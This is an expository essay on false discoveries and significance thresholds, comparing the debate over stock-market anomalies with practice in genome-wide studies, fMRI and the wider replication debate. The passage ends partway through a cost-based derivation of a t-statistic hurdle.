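In a 2020 paper, Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang rebuilt 452 anomalies, which are patterns in stock returns that standard models don't explain. Digital AI Finance's *The Factor Zoo and the Replication Crisis* reports that 65% of them failed the conventional t-statistic hurdle of 1.96. At 2.78, the hurdle that Harvey and colleagues had calculated with Benjamini-Yekutieli at 5%, 82% failed. The failure rate was highest among the 106 anomalies related to trading frictions, such as the cost of buying and selling a stock, where 102 failed at 1.96. Without that group, the failure rate at 1.96 would be about 55%.

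Hou, Xue and Zhang weighted stocks by market value and set the cutoffs for their top and bottom groups using only New York Stock Exchange stocks, which tend to be from larger companies. Without these cutoffs, tiny companies can fill both groups. In an earlier draft of their paper, 286 of 447 anomalies failed. BloombergQuint's *Forget Factors, Paper Says Most Market Anomalies Are Imaginary* quotes the draft's explanation for why the results differed so much from the original studies: "The key word is microcaps." Microcaps, the smallest listed companies, make up most of the stocks but very little of the market's value.

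Weighting alone can greatly change how many strategies look significant. Chen reports that 32.5% of the mined accounting strategies have t-statistics beyond 2 when they hold stocks in equal amounts, but only 10.7% of the same strategies do when they weight stocks by value. Chen and Zimmermann instead rebuilt 207 published predictors using the original papers' methods, and 183 replicated with t-statistics above 1.96.

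An anomaly that failed in the 2020 study was not necessarily a lucky result in the original one. Hou, Xue and Zhang used much of the same stock-market history as the original researchers, and a lucky result will still appear when someone repeats the same test on the same data. Their results mainly show that many anomalies depend on companies too small to matter to a large investor. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to trade on them, but a return confined to small companies can still be real. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) nevertheless treats both failure rates as measurements of the problem that most claimed findings are false.

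The failures are still some evidence of luck. A researcher who tries both weightings and reports only the better result has run an undisclosed second test, and the published result will tend to look worse under the other weighting.

### A limit on the false share

Chen calculates the largest share of findings that could be false, using a search in which every test is visible. The argument has three steps:

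1. Luck puts about 5% of null signals beyond 2, so, as in the Benjamini-Hochberg formula, the false share of discoveries is at most 5% ÷ the share of all signals beyond 2.
2. Among about 29,000 equal-weighted accounting strategies, 33% are beyond 2, so at most 15% of those discoveries are false.
3. Only 21.5% of the mined strategies have a t-statistic within 0.5 of zero, compared with about 38% of null signals. By Storey's method, at most 56% of the strategies are therefore null, and 56% of 15% is about 9%.

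In the earlier comparison with published predictors, about a fifth of mined strategies were beyond 2. The share is higher here, probably because the earlier searches used shorter periods of data.

Chen checked both limits in simulations with 29,000 strategies, using resampled months of real returns so that the strategies moved together as they do in the market. The limits held on average across many simulated histories, whether 1% or 99% of the strategies were null, but they are not guaranteed to hold in any single history.

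The limits are much looser for value-weighted strategies, as the next table shows. The adjusted returns are alphas relative to the listed factors.

| Mined accounting strategies | Share beyond 2 | Simple limit | Storey-type limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted, raw returns | 32.5% | 15% | 9% |
| Value-weighted, raw returns | 10.7% | 47% | 41% |
| Value-weighted, adjusted for the market | 17.1% | 29% | 22% |
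| Value-weighted, adjusted for market, size and value | 18.6% | 27% | 20% |
| Value-weighted, adjusted for those three and momentum | 13.5% | 37% | 31% |

All the limits are below 50%, so Chen's conclusion that most discoveries are real holds in every row. But for an investor who buys large companies and cares about raw returns, a limit of 41% still allows for many false discoveries. The true share of false discoveries could be far lower, since Storey's method counts many weak but real strategies as null.

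The June 2025 version of Chen's paper applies the simple limit to summary figures from nine earlier studies. In eight of them, at most 25% of the findings could be false.

### Whether researchers do as well as blind mining

Chen's limits apply directly only to mined strategies. Extending them to published findings requires assuming that the ideas researchers test, including those they never publish, are real at least as often as ratios that a computer generates blindly. Chen considers this cautious because experts should find real signals at a higher rate than a simple algorithm.

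In the comparison described earlier, published predictors and mined strategies earned almost the same returns after the original sample periods, which suggests that they do about equally well. If far more of the published predictors had been null, they should have earned much less. Their later returns may even understate how good they were, because publication attracted investors who traded some of the returns away.

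The premise also depends on what data the computer mines. Among strategies built from ticker letters, only about 5% would have t-statistics beyond 2 in either direction, and Chen's simple upper limit on the share of false findings would rise to 100%. For the premise to hold, researchers therefore have to do as well as someone who mines company accounts, which is harder than matching someone who mines random data.

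That comparison is reasonable for studies of company accounts, but less so for the rest of Harvey and colleagues' list. They classified 113 of their factors as common, meaning each represents a risk that affects many stocks at once. Forty of these were macroeconomic, such as growth in consumption. The success rate of accounting ratios is poor evidence about those factors. Chen's narrower claim covers only signals that predict which stocks will earn more.

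### "Insignificant" and "false"

Chen argues that the original claim confuses two meanings of "false", failing a test and having a true return of zero. The count of 158 factors includes every factor that failed the Bonferroni hurdle, even those with nonzero true returns. The early estimate that 91% of mined discoveries were lucky rested on the same mistake.

The original paper uses both meanings. In one passage, Harvey and colleagues write that if a factor is insignificant, the null hypothesis is true. But in their example of 700 tests, a factor can be insignificant and still real, since 100 real factors failed the hurdle and went unpublished.

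Their statistical model also contradicts the claim that most findings are false. In the model, a factor's true return is either zero or positive, and small positive returns are more common than large ones. They assumed that they observed every factor with a t-statistic above 2.57 but only half of those between 1.96 and 2.57. They then estimated how many factors had been tried, and what share had a true return of zero, by finding the values that best reproduced the published t-statistics.

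Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between factors, which they thought most plausible, they estimated that researchers had tried 1,378 factors and that 44% were null, leaving about 766 real ones. They admitted that this seemed high, because most economists expect only a handful of true risk factors, and noted that many of the real factors had very low Sharpe ratios.

By these estimates, about 612 of the factors were null, and 5% of those, or about 31, would pass the t-statistic hurdle of 1.96 by luck. In the model, 353 factors pass in total, so about 9% of them are false. Chen gets the same figure by simulating the model.

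Harvey and colleagues also tried the harsher assumption that two thirds of the results with t-statistics between 1.96 and 2.57 were missing. The table applies Bayes' rule to both sets of estimates.

| | Half missing | Two thirds missing |
|---|---|---|
| Null share of all factors tried | 44% | 72% |
| False share of all factors above 1.96 | 9% | 24% |
| Chance that a factor at exactly 2.0 is null | 30% | 58% |
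| Chance that a factor at exactly 3.0 is null | 5% | 15% |

Most discoveries are real in both columns of the table, but a new factor with a t-statistic of 2.0 still warrants caution. The false share is an average over factors with t-statistics of 5 or 6, which are almost certainly real, and factors that barely pass, which are much more likely to be null. So a hurdle of 3.0 can be reasonable for judging a single new finding even if only 9% of existing findings are false.

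Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026), in *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, give a new argument for a t-statistic hurdle of at least 3.0 that doesn't require knowing how many tests researchers ran. They also recommend reporting the local false discovery rate, the probability that a signal with a particular t-statistic is null, as in the last two rows of the table. Reporting this rate is more useful than calling a factor true or false because readers can decide how much risk to accept.

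A hurdle of 3.0 also misses many real factors. Under the more favourable estimates, about 320 real factors would have t-statistics above 1.96 and about 190 would exceed 3.0. Raising the hurdle from 1.96 to 3.0 would therefore remove about 130 real factors along with 29 null ones. About three quarters of the real factors that researchers tried would fall short of 3.0. Chen points out that in this model a few factors with a large true return, 1.5% a month, fail the Bonferroni hurdle of about 3.8.

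### Why published results can't settle the hurdle

The table's two columns differ only in the assumed number of missing results. Chen argues in a separate paper that one can hardly tell from published results which column is right. This is a problem of weak identification, meaning that very different values of an unknown quantity would produce almost the same data.

The share of all tried factors that are null is unknown. Most null factors have small t-statistics, which journals rarely publish. Only about 1% of null factors have t-statistics above 2.57, compared with about 31% of real factors in the model that Harvey and colleagues estimated. So even if two thirds of all tried factors were null, they would make up only about 6% of the t-statistics above 2.57, and the published results would look nearly the same as if none were null.

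The right hurdle, by contrast, depends heavily on the share of factors that are null. In the model, a hurdle of 2.27 keeps the false discovery rate at 5% if 44% of factors are null, but any hurdle, even zero, would do if none were, because no discovery could then be false.

To measure the uncertainty, Chen repeatedly drew random samples from the 183 published predictors and re-estimated the model on each. The 90% range for the null share ran from 0% to 70%, and the range for the hurdle that gives a 5% false discovery rate ran from 0 to 3.0. The data therefore can't show whether the hurdle should rise from 2, stay there or fall.

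The share of published findings that are false is easier to estimate, because it depends mostly on large t-statistics, which are well observed. In the same model, a real factor is about 280 times as likely as a null one to have a t-statistic near 4. Even if 90% of all factors tried were null, a published factor with a t-statistic of 4 would have about a 3% chance of being null. Chen estimates with 95% confidence that at most 22% of published predictors are false, and that luck inflated their t-statistics by at most 28%.

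This confidence would be unjustified if nearly all the factors researchers tried were null, because even the largest t-statistics might then come mostly from luck. Chen thinks the data make it unlikely that more than 90% of them are null.

Researchers also cannot use published results to estimate how many real signals the hurdle has missed, because this requires the t-statistics of factors that failed, most of which are unpublished. Mined data avoid this problem because the researcher sees every result, including the failures.

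### A model of all the factors at once

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, divide the pessimists' case into two charges. The first is that researchers can't reproduce findings with the same data, or with slightly different data and methods. The second is that findings are reproducible but come from trying many hypotheses, so they won't appear in new samples. The failures reported by Hou, Xue and Zhang belong mainly to the first charge, and the argument about hidden tests belongs to the second.

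Their Bayesian model starts from the assumption that a factor's alpha, measured here against the market alone, is probably close to zero. It then estimates all the factors together:

true alpha = part shared by all factors + part shared by its theme + part of its own

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen group related factors into 13 themes, such as value, momentum and profitability. The estimate for each factor rises if the other factors in its theme did well and falls if they did badly.

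Suppose a factor has a measured alpha of 0.4% a month with a standard error of 0.2%, so its t-statistic is 2. Suppose also that the part of alpha shared within a theme has a standard deviation of 0.3% across themes, and the part specific to each factor has a standard deviation of 0.1%. The table shows the estimated alpha when the factor stands alone and when it belongs to a theme of ten factors with independent estimation errors.

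| Evidence | Estimated alpha per month | Chance that true alpha is below zero |
|---|---|---|
| The factor alone | 0.29% | 5% |
| Nine related factors, each measured at 0.4% | 0.38% | about 0.01% |
| Nine related factors that average zero | 0.11% | 15% |

A Bonferroni correction would raise the hurdle in both of the last two cases because there are more tests, whereas the Bayesian estimate rises in one and falls in the other. Jensen and colleagues find that the large number of observed factors strengthens the evidence overall. In real data, factors overlap, so the luck in their returns is correlated and related factors add less information than in the example. The result also depends on how the researchers choose the themes, because a weak factor looks better when it is grouped with strong ones.

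They conclude that researchers can replicate most factors, and that most of the 13 themes contribute significantly to the portfolio with the best balance of risk and return. They also tested the factors on stocks in 93 countries and found that most worked there too. This is good evidence against the second charge, because most of the original studies searched US data. However, countries' stock markets move together, so 93 countries provide far fewer than 93 independent tests.

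*Factors or Fake?* (Chib, Xiao and Zhao, 2026) classifies 132 of 153 anomalies as spanned, meaning that exposure to other factors already accounts for their returns. Despite the paper's title, this is evidence that the anomalies are redundant, not that they are false. A spanned anomaly may have a real return, but an investor who already holds those other factors has little reason to buy it.

### Searches that nobody recorded

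In *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026) object to any estimate of the share of findings that are false based on reported results. They prove that in-sample statistics alone can't identify the false discovery rate when the reported results come from search and selection.

Suppose researchers report 1,000 t-statistics and 64% of them exceed 1.96. If each came from a single test, Chen's simple formula would limit the false share of these discoveries to about 8%. But if every signal were null and each researcher had tried 20 independent versions and reported the best, 64% would also exceed 1.96, and all of those discoveries would be false. Researchers therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the share above 1.96 alone.

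The full set of reported t-statistics gives some further clues, because a researcher would have to test many more signals to find a very large t-statistic by luck. The table shows how many independent null signals a researcher would have to test to have a 50% chance that at least one exceeds a given t-statistic.

| t-statistic | Null signals needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | about 260 |
| 4 | about 11,000 |
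| 6 | about 350 million |

Chen (2021), in *The Limits of p-Hacking*, tests the extreme claim that all of the 300 or so published factors are spurious. Dozens of them have t-statistics above 6. If 10,000 researchers each tried eight factors a day, they would test about 29 million a year. They would find a t-statistic above 6 by luck about once every 17 years, so finding two dozen would take around 400 years.

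That calculation makes the extreme claim untenable, as long as the normal curve describes luck far from zero. It provides little reassurance about a t-statistic of 2.5, because testing about 55 signals gives an even chance of finding one that large by luck. Even a t-statistic of 4 takes only about 11,000 tests, which a computer can easily run. The theorem therefore matters most for factors with modest t-statistics, which are also the ones that the choice of hurdle affects.

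According to mrzepczynski (2026), in *False discovery rate in finance*, López de Prado and Fabozzi also use lower bounds on the false share to suggest that most reported discoveries are likely false. LeCompte, in *False Discovery Iceberg in Finance Research?*, writes that their conclusions draw on their experience in empirical finance and a model of unreported testing. Any such bound requires information about unreported tests because, by their own theorem, the false share can't be learned from the reported statistics alone. If researchers ran fewer of these tests than the model assumes, the bound would be too high.

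The theorem doesn't undermine Chen's 15% limit for mined strategies, because those results include every ratio in the search, including the failures, with one t-statistic for each. An unseen search could still have influenced the design if, for example, someone chose accounting data or equal weighting because they had worked before. But a few choices that apply to all 29,000 strategies leave much less room for luck than choosing the best version of each strategy separately.

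The theorem does cast doubt on the inference from mined strategies to published ones. A researcher who tries 20 versions of every idea could have many more false discoveries than a computer that tests each ratio once, even if the researcher's ideas are better. In-sample t-statistics can't rule this out, so the premise that researchers do at least as well as blind mining needs other evidence.

Returns from after the original sample provide evidence on how many findings are false, because luck in the original data doesn't carry over, however many versions the researcher tried. Null factors should earn nothing on average in the later data. McLean and Pontiff found that average returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication. If null and real factors had similar measured returns in the original sample, and the real ones didn't improve afterward, at most about 26%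 of the factors were null. For half of them to be null, the real ones would have had to earn about 48% more than their original measured returns.

Harvey and colleagues argue that the true decline is larger, because an early version of that study left out the 10 of 82 anomalies whose original results McLean and Pontiff could not reproduce. Counting a similar share of anomalies as having lost their entire return would raise both the decline and the limit on the false share from 26% to about 35%. If this estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, like Chen and Zimmermann's similar estimate, a false share of one half would be about one and a half standard errors above the limit. That is unlikely but possible. The actual false share is probably below the limit, because luck also inflated the original returns of the real factors.

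## The same trade-off in genetics, brain imaging and the replication debate

Geneticists have used a very strict significance threshold for about twenty years, and their largest samples have grown about a hundredfold in that time. They can therefore check how many of the signals that missed the threshold in small samples were real.

### A hurdle for the whole genome

A genome-wide association study covers hundreds of thousands of points where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. At each of these points, called variants, researchers test whether people with one version are, say, taller or more likely to have a disease. By convention, a variant counts as a discovery only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, the Bonferroni cutoff for a million tests at 5%. This corresponds to a t-statistic of about 5.5.

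Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas proposed the threshold in 1996. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, explain that the million tests came from assuming 100,000 genes, with five variants in each and a separate test for each variant's two versions. Humans turned out to have only about 20,000 genes, but better methods gave a similar threshold. Dudbridge and Gusnanto took DNA data from about 3,000 British people, randomly labelled half of them as patients, and recorded the smallest p-value in the scan. They repeated this 10,000 times, extrapolated to full coverage of the genome, and estimated a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, equivalent to about 690,000 independent tests. The number of tests is below a million partly because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together.

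Their scan included only about 360,000 variants, for which a threshold of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ would have been enough. But they argue that the threshold should reflect the whole genome, however many variants a study tests, because the chance that a given association is real doesn't depend on which genotyping chip the study used. The genome therefore sets a natural limit on the size of a geneticist's search, whereas stock-market researchers can always construct another ratio to test.

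### Predicting schizophrenia from variants that failed

The International Schizophrenia Consortium (2009), in *Common polygenic variation contributes to risk of schizophrenia*, compared 3,322 people with schizophrenia and 3,587 without it. None of the variants it measured directly passed the genome-wide threshold, and one that it inferred from neighbouring variants barely did. The consortium then tried using the failures to predict the disease:

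1. Reduce the data to 74,062 variants that are roughly independent of one another.
2. Estimate each variant's effect in the men, and keep every variant with a p-value below 0.5.
3. Give each woman a score by adding up the versions she carries, weighted by their estimated effects in men.
4. Check whether women with schizophrenia have higher scores than women without it.

They did, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸. The score used 37,655 variants and explained about 3% of the variation in who had the disease. It predicted better as the consortium relaxed the cutoff, even though a cutoff of 0.5 hardly selects at all, since about 37,000 variants would have passed it if none were associated with the disease.

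A variant can be far too weak to pass the threshold and still improve a score. Suppose the risky version of a variant makes up 30% of copies in the population and raises the risk of schizophrenia by 5%. In a sample of this size, its expected t-statistic is about 1.3. It has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of passing the genome-wide threshold, but its estimated effect has a 90% chance of being in the right direction. Adding up thousands of such variants cancels much of the noise. Mined stock strategies behaved similarly when Chen and colleagues accepted every strategy with a t-statistic above 0.5.

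Scores based on the full sample explained 3.2% and 2.3% of the variation in two other groups of European ancestry. They also predicted bipolar disorder but none of the six non-psychiatric diseases the consortium tried, which makes a general flaw in the method less likely. In simulations, 100 variants with larger effects could not reproduce the results. Most of them would have had p-values below 0.01, so adding weaker variants would have made prediction worse instead of better.

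The consortium predicted that a score based on 20,000 patients and as many controls would explain over 20% of the variation. *Psychosis Polyrisk Score (PPS) for the Detection of Individuals At-Risk* reports that the score from a 2014 study with 36,989 patients explained up to 18%. *Molecular Signatures of Schizophrenia and Insights into Potential Biological Convergence* reports that 108 regions of the genome passed the strict threshold in that study, and 287 in a later one. Most of the real variants are probably still undetected. *Genomic findings in schizophrenia and their implications* gives a lower bound of about 10,000.

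The 2009 scores were little use for predicting whether a particular person would become ill, and the consortium advised against using them in clinical tests. They explained only 0.4% of the variation among African Americans.

### What larger samples found for height

The first three genome-wide studies of height, with more than 50,000 people between them, found 54 regions that together explained only about 5% of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. Family studies suggested that genes explain about 80%. Geneticists called the gap "missing heritability".

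In 2010, Jian Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in height all the common variants explain together, without deciding which were real. They checked whether distantly related people with more similar DNA also had more similar heights. *Genome-wide association studies and genetic architecture of common human diseases* reports that the measured variants explained 45% of the variation, or 54% after a correction for imperfect coverage of the genome. So most of the genetic signal was already in the data, but in variants that individually missed the significance threshold.

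Larger samples confirmed this. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that a study of about 180,000 people found 180 regions that explained just over 10% of the variation. In 2022, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* used data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants, which explained 40% of the variation in new samples of European ancestry. Each of those variants explains an average of about 0.0033%. The table gives the chance, calculated from the normal curve, that a variant passes the threshold in a single study of each size.

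| Variation in height explained | 50,000 people | 180,000 people | 5.4 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 11% | nearly 100% |
| 0.0033% | 0.002% | 0.1% | nearly 100% |

All three studies used the same threshold. With 5.4 million people, it sacrificed little predictive power. The 12,111 variants that passed explained 40% of the variation, and a score using about a million variants explained 45%. Even with a sample this large, the 12,111 variants explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in populations of other ancestries. Investors can't solve the problem by enlarging their sample in this way, because the stock market has only one history.

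### Why geneticists kept the strict hurdle

Before genome-wide studies, geneticists usually picked a few genes that seemed biologically plausible and tested them at the 5% level. Most of the associations they found this way were unreliable. In 2002, Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed 166 associations that researchers had tested at least three times, and only six had replicated consistently. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues examined 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes.

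Dudbridge and Gusnanto blame over-optimistic assumptions about how likely the chosen genes were to be real. Their argument uses odds:

odds that a discovery is real = odds before the test × power ÷ significance level

At the 5% level with 80% power, a significant result multiplies the odds that an association is real by 16. Odds of 1 to 2 before the test become 8 to 1, but odds of 1 to 1,000 become only about 1 to 60, so the discovery is almost certainly false. A result that passes a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ multiplies the odds by two million, even when power is only 10%. As of 2008, Dudbridge and Gusnanto knew of no association past that threshold that had turned out to be false.

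Researchers once expected only a handful of genes per disease. A large early study by the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium assumed that ten of a million independent regions were linked to a disease. If there are really 10,000, the odds before testing are a thousand times better, but weak effects undo most of the advantage that would justify a much lower hurdle. Suppose 10,000 of a million independent variants are real, each with an expected t-statistic of 1.3. A hurdle of 3.5 would let through about 140 real variants and 460 null ones.

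A laboratory that spent years studying genes from that list would waste most of its time. The score doesn't have this problem, because using it doesn't require knowing which associations are real. Geneticists can therefore keep the strict threshold for naming genes and use far more variants for prediction.

### Brain scans with too many discoveries

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in tens of thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers compare each voxel between two tasks or two groups of people, so many voxels look active by chance. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues demonstrated this by scanning a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A few voxels looked active until the researchers corrected for multiple testing.

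Correcting voxel by voxel misses so much that most researchers test clusters instead. They mark every voxel with a p-value below a cutoff such as 0.01, then keep any group of neighbouring marked voxels that is larger than noise would usually produce. To calculate that size, the software has to assume how noise spreads through the brain.

In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) checked this assumption with scans of 396 healthy people at rest. They treated the scans as if the people had been doing tasks, drew random groups, and ran about two million analyses with the three most common software packages, so any significant result was a false discovery. With a first cutoff of 0.01, cluster tests that should have produced a false discovery in 5% of analyses did so in up to 60%. A popular informal rule, a cutoff of 0.001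 with clusters of at least ten voxels, produced a false discovery in 50% to 90% of analyses with nearly all the software.

The packages relied on the correlation between voxels fading quickly with distance. In real scans it fades much more slowly, so noise makes larger clusters than the packages allowed for. For single voxels, the same packages were often too strict. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), confirmed both problems in three million analyses. Both were mostly solved by shuffling the group labels to find out how large clusters get by chance.

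News reports said that the findings threatened 40,000 studies, a number the paper had suggested. Nichols regretted that number, and estimated in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) that about 3,500 papers had used the worst setting. Another 13,000 or so had used no correction for multiple testing. A reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argues that cluster tests fail only with a lenient first cutoff. That is mostly right, but Nichols notes that the error rate was almost always above 5% even with a cutoff of 0.001.

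### Brain scans with too few

Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2020), in *Cluster failure or power failure?*, studied the opposite error. They treated the results from nearly 500 people as the truth, drew smaller groups from them, and counted how many true effects each group detected. With a properly working cluster correction, researchers would find fewer than 20% of medium-sized effects, about a third as many as without any correction. (A medium-sized effect here means a difference of half a standard deviation.)

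Noble, Mejia and colleagues (2022), in *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, ran a similar test on about 35,800 connections between brain regions, with 1,000 people doing seven tasks. In groups of 40, a method that controlled the chance of any false discovery found a medium-sized difference in a single connection 3% of the time. Controlling the FDR instead raised this to 80%.

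The gap is so large because nearly all the connections were real signals. With 40 people, a difference of half a standard deviation has an expected t-statistic of about 3.2, but Bonferroni requires at least 4.8 for 35,800 tests. In the full data, 87% of connections differed between task and rest, so the FDR threshold can be close to 2. For tests on whole networks of connections, Noble and colleagues found that switching to FDR control helped about as much as doubling the number of people.

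Fewer than 1% of the detections were false, but almost every connection had a real effect, so Noble and colleagues mainly counted a detection as false if it had the wrong sign. Errors became more common when they treated small effects as null. Comparing a task with rest is also an easy case, because the whole brain changes.

The effects in most brain research are much smaller. Noble, Shearer and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging*, combined 63 studies covering 52,979 people and corrected the estimated effects for exaggeration from sampling noise. The table shows roughly how many people a study needs to have adequate power (80%) for half of all the effects in the brain.

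| Effects studied | No correction | FDR | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections during a task | 700 | 700 | 3,500 |
| Activity during a task | 1,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Links to physical traits, such as age | 2,000 | 3,500 | 13,000 |

A study of links between the brain and psychological traits would need about 16,000 people even without a correction, so loosening the correction wouldn't make 50 people enough to detect effects that small. But Noble and colleagues estimate that fewer than 50 people would be enough to detect a typical effect if the study combined many brain areas into one test.

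They also checked whether the weaker areas contain useful information. Expanding the analysis from the strongest 5% of brain areas to the strongest 50% increased the combined effect by 34% for physical traits, 20% for activity during tasks and 8% for psychological traits. These gains are worthwhile, but small relative to the tenfold increase in the number of areas.

### A formula for the share of findings that are true

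The debate about false findings spread well beyond these fields after John Ioannidis published *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* in 2005. Harvey and colleagues later made almost the same claim about finance. Ioannidis's argument rests on a formula that uses the same logic as Dudbridge and Gusnanto's odds. If *R* is the number of real effects that researchers test for every null one, and α is the significance level, then

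share of findings that are true = (power × *R*) ÷ (power × *R* + α)

Suppose researchers test 100 real effects and 1,000 null ones, so *R* is 0.1. The studies have 80% power at the 5% level in the first two rows of the table and 20% in the last two. Sample sizes stay the same throughout.

| Power at the 5% level | Significance level | Real effects found | Null effects accepted | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
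| 80% | 0.05 | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| 80% | 0.005 | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| 20% | 0.005 | 5 | 5 | about half |

Whether most findings are false therefore depends on power and *R*, and Ioannidis assumed values for both instead of measuring them. In 2014, Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek used p-values from abstracts in leading medical journals to estimate that about 14% of reported findings were false. Ioannidis objected to their data and method, and selective reporting could make such an estimate too low.

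Ioannidis also added a term for bias, the share of otherwise negative results that researchers report as positive. A bias of 10% would reduce the share of true findings in the first row from 62% to 36%. Lowering the significance level to 0.005 would then leave it at about 34%, because nearly all the false findings would come from bias instead of chance. In practice, a lower level should also reduce bias, since it is harder to push a null result below 0.005 than below 0.05. But the calculation suggests that a stricter threshold does little if researchers can still get null results under it.

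### The proposal to use 0.005

In 2017, Daniel Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed lowering the p-value threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 and calling results between the two "suggestive". They calculated that a p-value of 0.05 is typically evidence of only about 3 to 1 in favour of a real effect over no effect, while 0.005 is evidence of at least 14 to 1. In a large psychology replication project they cited, about half of the original findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with about a quarter of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

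To keep power at 80%, researchers would need samples about 70% larger. Benjamin and colleagues thought this was worth it, and stressed that journals should still publish suggestive results. Real effects that fail the stricter test would then remain available to other researchers. If journals didn't publish them, the losses would be those in the table above, which are 30 of the 80 real effects when power is high and about three quarters of them when power is low.

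Daniël Lakens and 87 colleagues replied in 2018 that researchers should choose and justify a significance level for each study. A single stricter level could lead researchers to run fewer and larger studies, leaving less money for replications. Blakeley McShane and four colleagues, including the statistician Andrew Gelman, wanted to drop the threshold and treat the p-value as one piece of evidence among several. Benjamin and colleagues' proposal applied to each new claim regardless of how many tests lay behind it, so it didn't deal with multiple testing.

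### Whether to adjust at all

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers shouldn't routinely adjust for multiple comparisons. He objected to treating chance as the first explanation for every finding, because scientists study data in the expectation that nature has regularities. If the effects are real, adjustment only makes researchers miss more of them. Rothman thought it better to pursue some leads that turn out to be wrong than to miss important ones. His argument is persuasive for a study of a few plausible causes of a disease, but much less so for tests of ticker symbols or candidate genes.

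In 2012, Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They thought true effects are rarely exactly zero, so the errors that matter are getting an effect's sign wrong or greatly exaggerating its size. A Bonferroni correction widens the margin of error around each estimate but leaves the estimate itself unchanged. They recommended shrinking the estimates with a multilevel model instead. This requires the results of all the comparisons, so other people can't do it if a researcher reports only the best of 20.

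The psychologist Mark Rubin defends unadjusted tests even when researchers report them selectively. Suppose a researcher tests two null hypotheses at the 5% level and reports only the significant one. The chance of at least one false discovery is 9.8%. Rubin (2026), in *p-hacking inflates Type I error rates in the error statistical approach*, argues that this figure matters for judging the whole testing procedure, but not for a claim about the reported hypothesis alone, where the error rate is still 5%.

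Rubin has a point about unrelated hypotheses, since testing whether coffee causes headaches doesn't change the evidence on whether tea does. But selective reporting often involves several versions of the same test, such as with and without the outliers. When each version uses a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one rejects a true null hypothesis is higher than 5%.

In 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated a researcher who had two outcomes to choose from, could add more participants after looking at the results, could control for gender, and could drop one of three experimental conditions. When there was no real effect, using all four options raised the chance of a significant result from 5% to 61%. A Bonferroni correction would help only if the researcher disclosed every analysis they had tried. Many psychologists now publish their analysis plans before collecting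 data so that readers know how many tests there were.

### Recent replication results

Large replication projects show how often published findings hold up, regardless of how researchers searched for them. In 2026, Andrew Tyner and colleagues published replications of findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the papers replicated, and the typical effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. In biomedicine, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported in 2025 that between 15% and 45% of 47 laboratory experiments replicated, depending on the definition of success.

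These results are much worse than those for published stock predictors, which kept most of their returns in the first years after the original samples. The poor results support stricter standards in those fields. But a replication rate of 50% doesn't mean that half the findings were false, because a replication can also miss a real effect. A study of 120 people would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.10. If luck exaggerated the original result, a replication sized to detect that result may be too small to detect the weaker true effect.

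## When a strict correction is the right choice

A regulator that approves a useless drug may leave patients without a better one, whereas an investor who adds a useless strategy to a large portfolio may lose little more than the trading costs. The formulas for Bonferroni and the false discovery rate procedures don't include the harm done by a false positive. A researcher who can estimate that harm can use it to derive a significance threshold.

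### A hurdle derived from costs

The derivation uses the local false discovery rate, the chance that a signal at a particular t-statistic is null. Near a hurdle, this rate is higher than the average for all the signals beyond it. In the earlier pool of 8,000 null signals and 2,000 real ones with an expected t-statistic of 2, about 6% of the signals with t-statistics at least 3 from zero are null, compared with about 13% of those exactly 3 from zero. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, warn that researchers who mistake the average for the local rate will be systematically overconfident.

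Let the gain be the value of adopting a real signal, and the loss the cost of adopting a null one. If *L* is the local false discovery rate, adopting the signal pays on average when (1 − *L*) × gain is greater than *L* × loss, or

*L* < gain ÷ (gain + loss)

Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, use this rule. If the loss is 19 times the gain, a signal is worth adopting only if its chance of being null is below 5%. (Harvey and Liu's ratio of misses to false discoveries is another way to weigh the two errors.)

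For the pool of 10,000 signals, the rule gives a hurdle in three steps:

1. Before the test, the odds that a signal is real are 2,000 to 8,000, or 1/4.
2. A real signal is about ½ × e^(2*t* − 2) times as likely as a null one to have a t-statistic *t* away from zero. The ½ is there because luck can push a null signal in either direction, while a real signal that far out is almost always on its true side.
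3. After the test, the odds are therefore e^(2*t* − 2) ÷ 8. The signal is worth adopting if they exceed *R*, the loss divided by the gain.

Solving for *t* gives

hurdle = 1 + ½ × ln(8*R*)

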